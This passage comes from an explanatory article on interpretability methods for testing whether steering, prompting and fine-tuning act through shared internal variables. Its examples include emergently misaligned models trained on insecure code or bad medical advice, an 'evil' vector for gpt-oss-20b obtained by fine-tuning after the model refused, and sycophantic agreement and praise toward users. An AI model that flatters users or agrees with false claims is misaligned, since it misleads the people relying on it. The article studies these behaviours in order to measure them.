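In the Olmo model that Li and colleagues trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. The two kinds of training may produce misalignment through different variables, or the insecure-code direction may also contain something that restrains misbehaviour. Most disagreements between methods have rival explanations like these:

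| Pattern | What it suggests | Rival explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method fails | The model has no such variable, or the method can't reach it | The score was already high; the researcher chose a poor layer; the model refused to write the examples | Try a direction from another source |
| Signs reverse | One label covers several variables | The researcher chose the sign after seeing results; general damage lowers the score | Fix the sign in advance and compare with matched controls |
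| Scores agree but side effects differ | At least one method changes something besides the trait | One method pushes harder or damages the model | Match the strengths and subtract the controls' effects |
| Averages agree but different questions bring out the trait | The methods use different mechanisms | Both raise one variable, but by different amounts on different questions | Measure the variable on each question |
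| An effect appears at inference but not in training | The model learns the trait by another route | The weights compensate for the push during training | Test the trained model with the push on and off |

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to steer two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, towards 53 traits. On nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, steering added only 2 to 4 points out of 100 on average. Both models already scored at least 70 on these traits, so the small gains don't show that the models lack internal variables for them.

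The other failure was in extracting an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b. The usual method averages over evil answers, and the model refused to write any. But a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model did bring out the trait in the original, although some refusals remained in its written reasoning. The method had failed because of the refusals, and the original model's later layers could still respond to the vector.

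A reversed sign can also come from the research procedure. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), the steering vector is the average change in activations when a user suggests a wrong answer. We might expect subtracting it to reduce sycophancy, but the researchers tried both signs on a development set and kept the one that worked better. Choosing the sign this way is sensible for improving answers. To test whether the vector represents sycophancy, it would be better to predict the sign in advance and count a reversal as a failure.

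General damage to the model can also move a score in one direction. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the real sycophancy vector raised the judge's score by 42.5 points. Control vectors of the same size, either random or built from the same answers with shuffled labels, lowered it in 8 of 10 tests. If a prompt raises sycophancy and a weak steering vector lowers it slightly, the vector may only have damaged the model.

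Fine-tuning and prompting can also make models evil on different questions. Li and colleagues measured how a question's distance from the insecure-code training data correlated with how evil the answer was. Averaged across four models, the correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 with an evil system prompt and +0.43 with eight evil examples in the prompt. This comparison used all 2,000 sampled questions instead of the 822 selected ones, so the selection can't explain the difference. The correlation for the system prompt ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 between models, so an average near zero doesn't mean that distance was irrelevant.

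### Sycophancy as several traits

Methods may also disagree because what looks like one trait is several. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three behaviours. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that knows the right answer but replies "5" shows sycophantic agreement. If the user's claim is correct and the model repeats it, that is genuine agreement. If the model calls the user brilliant, that is sycophantic praise, whatever answer it gives.

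They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from arithmetic problems and simple facts that the models knew. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement vectors were almost the same (cosine similarity 0.99), but by layer 25 they were nearly unrelated (0.07). The praise vector was nearly at right angles to both in every layer. The table shows the effects of steering in percentage points, averaged over layers:

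| Steering vector | Qwen3-30B: target | Qwen3-30B: most affected other behaviour | Llama-3.1-8B: target | Llama-3.1-8B: most affected other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that praise and agreement are separate, because the praise vector could have changed agreement but mostly didn't. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) adds that most such praise is about the user's work or ideas, so a model can praise an essay heavily without accepting any of its claims.

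The steering results are weaker evidence for two kinds of agreement, because a single agreement variable would have produced the same pattern. Before steering, the models accepted all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Raising a single variable would therefore make them accept more false claims without affecting their answers to true ones, while lowering it would make them reject true claims and barely affect their answers to false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues strengthened sycophantic agreement and weakened genuine agreement, which fits both effects. The vectors might differ in later layers only because the model also represents whether the claim is true.

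A test on common misconceptions avoids part of this problem, because Qwen3-30B already agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, so steering could raise or lower that rate. The sycophantic-agreement vector changed its target 4.5 times as much as the most affected other behaviour, and the genuine-agreement vector 2.9 times as much. But in longer conversations, the two vectors had similar effects, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals of the model's position per conversation.

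Sycophantic agreement may itself have several mechanisms. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for the attention heads that carry a user's wrong opinion to the point where the model answers. Of the 10 most important early heads, 8 were the same whether the user gave the letter of an option, named the answer in words or only described it. When the user just asked "Are you sure?", only 4 of the 10 were the same. Some of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer instead of promoting a new one.

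Researchers have nevertheless steered "sycophancy" with a single vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a vector built from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour. If praise lies along (4, 0) and agreement along (0, 4), adding a mixed vector of (2, 2) raises both. An overall score can also hide which behaviour changed. If a prompt raises praise by 40 points and agreement by 10, while fine-tuning raises praise by 10 and agreement by 40, the average rises by 25 points both times, although the two methods mostly changed different behaviours.

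### Why combining interventions is more informative

Combining interventions is a better test for a shared variable than running more methods side by side. If a prompt works through a particular variable, blocking that variable should weaken the prompt's effect. Running more methods side by side does little to distinguish a shared variable from separate routes, because trait scores should rise in either case.

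In the earlier example, the probability of a shared variable was 0.61 once the stock phrase had been largely ruled out. Suppose that blocking the candidate variable weakens the prompt's effect with probability 0.8 if the variable is shared and 0.1 otherwise. The probability of a shared variable then rises to about 0.93 if the effect weakens and falls to about 0.26 if it doesn't.

### Blocking a direction while prompting

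Suppose a prompt raises a trait score from 20 to 80. The researcher then projects out (ablates) a candidate direction while the model answers under the same prompt, and the score is 35. With a random direction projected out instead, it is 78. The share of the prompt's effect that each projection blocks is:

trait direction: (80 − 35) / (80 − 20) = 75%

random direction: (80 − 78) / (80 − 20) ≈ 3%

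The direction should come from text that doesn't depend on this prompt, such as letters by human staff. Otherwise, removing the direction could lower the score just by removing the prompt's effects on style.

Chen and colleagues used a similar design to study users' opinions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B factual questions with and without a wrong opinion, and kept only the questions where the opinion changed a correct answer. They then copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it. Copying the residual stream at the last token began to restore the correct answer around layer 12.

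To find out where the model selects its answer, the researchers swapped the labels of two options in a prompt that stated no user opinion, so the model had to give a different letter for the same answer. Copying activations from the original run into this one had almost no effect at layers before 17, so the layers just before 17 seem to carry the user's opinion rather than the final answer.

Removing a small set of early heads eliminated most of the sycophantic agreement and barely reduced accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads. These experiments only tested opinions from users, so a system prompt that asks for sycophancy might work through different heads.

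### Why the blocked share can mislead

The 75% figure assumes that removing the direction does not change the unprompted score. If that score stays at 20, the prompt still adds 15 points after the removal. But if it falls to 5, the prompt still adds 30 points, so the removal has blocked only half of the prompt's effect. The researcher therefore needs to measure the unprompted score with the direction removed.

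Removing the direction may also damage the model in general, and a judge may give garbled text a low score for agreeableness. As in Nadaf's experiment, random directions are too weak a control to rule this out. Researchers also need control directions along which activations vary as much as they do along the removed one, and they need to check the model's coherence and its performance on unrelated questions.

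The share can be too small when the prompt acts through redundant variables. Suppose either of two variables can raise the score to 80 alone. Blocking only one has no effect, so each appears to have a share of 0%, even though blocking both returns the score to 20. If the prompt instead needs both variables to raise the score, blocking either one removes the whole effect, and each has a share of 100%. The shares of different variables therefore needn't add up to 100%.

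*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes how to find hidden backups by removing the main components, then testing which of the others have become important. For traits, this would mean removing the best candidate direction and searching for a second one while the prompt is in place. Because this search may find something by chance, the researcher needs to compare it with the same number of attempts using random directions.

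Even without a full backup, later components may adjust when a direction is removed and partly restore the behaviour, an effect called self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each ablation as one dose of a disturbance whose size depends on the data. A single dose can't show whether a later component switches on as a backup or responds in proportion to the change in its input. Researchers can instead remove a quarter, half and all of the direction and plot the scores against the amount removed.

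Projecting a variable out can change it by more than the prompt did. If a prompt raises the variable from 4 to 5, projecting it out reduces it to 0, which is five times the change needed to undo the prompt. Holding the variable at 4 would be a fairer test of whether the prompt works through it.

Some researchers instead use statistics to estimate how much of an effect passes through a mediator. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes steering a model to be more or less confident and measuring how often it declined to answer. The analysis divides the effect between a change in confidence and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. A similar analysis could separate a change in how agreeable a model is from a change in how readily it gives way at a given level of agreeableness. But the division can be wrong if something the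 researchers didn't measure affects both the mediator and the answer, so directly blocking a variable gives better evidence.

### Blocking a direction in a fine-tuned model

Researchers can apply the same test to fine-tuning by projecting out a direction while the trained model answers. But if the direction comes from the trained model itself, a positive result shows only that fine-tuning works partly through that direction. This limit applies to Drake and Eberstadt's finding that removing a model's own persona direction halved its misalignment.

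A direction can connect fine-tuning with prompting only if it comes from prompts given to the original model. Nadaf projected out such a direction after fine-tuning, which removed 36% of the misalignment. That share matters less than whether the direction removes more misalignment than controls that change the activations by the same amount. A direction taken from the fine-tuned model could remove a larger share because of changes unrelated to prompting.

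### Transferring a direction between methods

In a transfer test, researchers extract a direction with one method and use it to produce or predict the effect of another method. For example, researchers obtained an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b through fine-tuning, and steering the original model with it produced the trait.

A direction can also transfer from one fine-tuned model to another. Nadaf recounts an experiment in which a direction from one misaligned model removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two others with different training data. All three came from the same original model through low-rank fine-tuning, which may have made them change in similar ways. The opposite result in Olmo shows that such transfers don't always work.

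*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether steering works like a prompt. If it does, taking the activation that the right prompt produces and copying it into the same place should be enough to change the answer. The steering vector should also work when it is no larger than the change the prompt makes to the activation. The controls are random vectors and vectors for other tasks, all of the same length. The experiments concern tasks, but researchers could run the same test on agreeableness.

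Li and colleagues instead fitted a direction in the original model's activations to predict how evil the fine-tuned model's answer to each question would be. They then reworded eight other questions or added random tokens, and used the direction to predict how the answers would change. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.33 to 0.75 across six tests, compared with −0.06 to 0.69 for the usual misalignment direction. The original model's activations therefore contain information about where the fine-tuned model will misbehave. But because they fitted the direction to the fine-tuned model's scores, its success doesn't show that prompting uses the same variable. A better test would be to fit the direction to the effects of prompts and then use it to predict the effects of fine-tuning.

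### Falsification with matched controls

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes stricter rules for claims that a model uses a particular variable. The control should go through the same procedure as the real intervention but contain no information about that variable. Researchers should choose the layer and position before seeing what the intervention does, and run the final test once on data they have set aside.

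To test a trait such as agreeableness, the researcher could shuffle the "high" and "low" labels on the answers and build a steering vector in the usual way. Like a random vector, this shuffled-label vector controls for the size of the change to the activations, but it also controls for whatever the extraction procedure picks up from the text. If it raises agreeableness nearly as much as the real vector does, the real vector's success is weak evidence of a trait variable.

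Eftekharizadeh applied these rules to models' explanations of their own answers. When told that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, three models gave that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. To test whether the models also used this cue when they later explained the answer, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction that identified the option named in the cue, then removed or replaced the activations along it. The test passed only if the control reproduced less than half of the real direction's effect, even at the upper end of its uncertainty interval.

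Llama-3.2-3B came closest to a convincing result among these three models. Its direction identified the cue very accurately (R² = 0.95) and had a larger effect than random directions distributed similarly to the activations. The result would have passed if those random directions had been the only control, but it failed because directions built from shuffled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect.

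A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one of the tests, but the real intervention changed its activations about 3 times as much as the shuffled control and 12 times as much as the random control. Vectors of equal length can produce edits of different sizes, because replacing a value changes more when the old and new values are further apart. Eftekharizadeh therefore recommends reporting how much each intervention actually changes the activations.

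Holding back data for a final test was also useful. When Eftekharizadeh removed the cue direction from Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was clearly positive on the data used to finalise the design (+0.0018, on a scale where changing the cue itself has an effect of 1). On the final test data, the effect was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero.

These rules need a lot of data, since about three-quarters of the 2,116 questions went into a final test that the researcher could use only once. They can also miss real variables. The researcher intervened at the layer where the cue was easiest to read, which was layer 2 or 3 in the models with reported layers, close to the cue's own words. The model might use the information later, in another form. Even in Llama-3.2-3B, the effect was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, so the intervention may have been too weak to test the idea well. Eftekharizadeh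 accepts that a failed test means only "not established".

### Confidence sequences

Researchers often check results after 100, 500 and 1,000 answers and stop once the effect looks convincing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't account for these repeated checks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends confidence sequences, which give an interval after every answer. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can stop at any time.

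A simple version shows the cost. For a score between 0 and 1, a fixed sample of size n gives a 95% interval with a half-width of at most

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

A half-width of 0.05 therefore takes 738 answers. To allow for repeated checks, Asiaee's simplest sequence replaces the error probability of 0.05 in the formula with 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²). After 738 answers, its half-width is about 0.11 instead of 0.05.

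A second version, based on bets against each possible value of the average, gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. In a test on GPT-2 Small, the researcher copied the outputs of 13 attention heads from a normal prompt into a corrupted one. The second version needed 102 runs to establish that this restored at least 90% of the normal behaviour, while the simple version needed 1,875. A researcher who tries several layers and reports the best still has to correct for the number of layers tried, for example by dividing the allowed 5% error rate by that number.

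The interval applies only to the mix of inputs and interventions the researcher chose. Asiaee tested whether a compressed image classifier behaved like the original when some internal values were swapped. The best compressed network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Likewise, a prompt's effect might depend on one variable in mild complaints but not in furious ones.

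Asiaee's score for restored behaviour is close to the blocked share, but it sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. This is a serious drawback for studying disagreement, because an intervention that increases a prompt's effect gets the same score as one that leaves it unchanged. If blocking a direction reduces a prompt's effect by 20% on half of the questions and increases it by 20% on the other half, the true average reduction is 0, but the average score is 10%. Asiaee notes that some confidence sequences don't need these limits but require other assumptions.

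A narrow interval also doesn't show that the researcher measured the right thing. If the judge scores compliments as agreeableness, a confidence sequence will precisely estimate the effect on compliments. Asiaee acknowledges that the method doesn't establish whether an explanation captures the model's causal structure.

### Matching claims to causal evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should first state exactly which causal question they are asking. They use three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For agreeableness, the levels would be:

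1. **Association:** does a quantity rise when the model is more agreeable?
2. **Intervention:** does changing the quantity change the average trait score?
3. **Counterfactual:** would this particular answer have been less agreeable if the quantity had been lower?

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. Successful steering answers the second question and gives researchers what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle". To show that the model also uses the direction as a variable, they recommend checking whether the direction works on new kinds of text, affects only the intended concept, and combines with other interventions as expected.

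A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could imply more than the evidence supported. For example, a paper might say that a layer "encodes" a concept when the researchers had only shown that a classifier could read it there. The pilot classified claims by their verbs, and many researchers use "encodes" without meaning anything causal, so these claims aren't necessarily wrong.

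A researcher can rerun a model on the same text with the same random seed and change only one quantity, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. For a single answer, Joshi and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic in thinking that counterfactual evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. It is still difficult to decide which value to give the quantity and whether to let later layers compensate for the change.

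Pragmatists object that researchers don't need to identify the true internal variable if a method works on a well-chosen test. This is reasonable for a company that only wants its customer-service model to be more agreeable. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test is evidence about new situations only if it rules out explanations under which the method would fail there. A vector that mostly adds compliments might pass a test on routine complaints but fail when a customer wants a refund.

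Their own approach relies on theorems that guarantee researchers can recover a variable under certain conditions. Nobody has shown that these conditions hold for personality traits in large language models. One practical condition is that the data must contain examples in which the variables change separately, such as agreeable letters with and without compliments.
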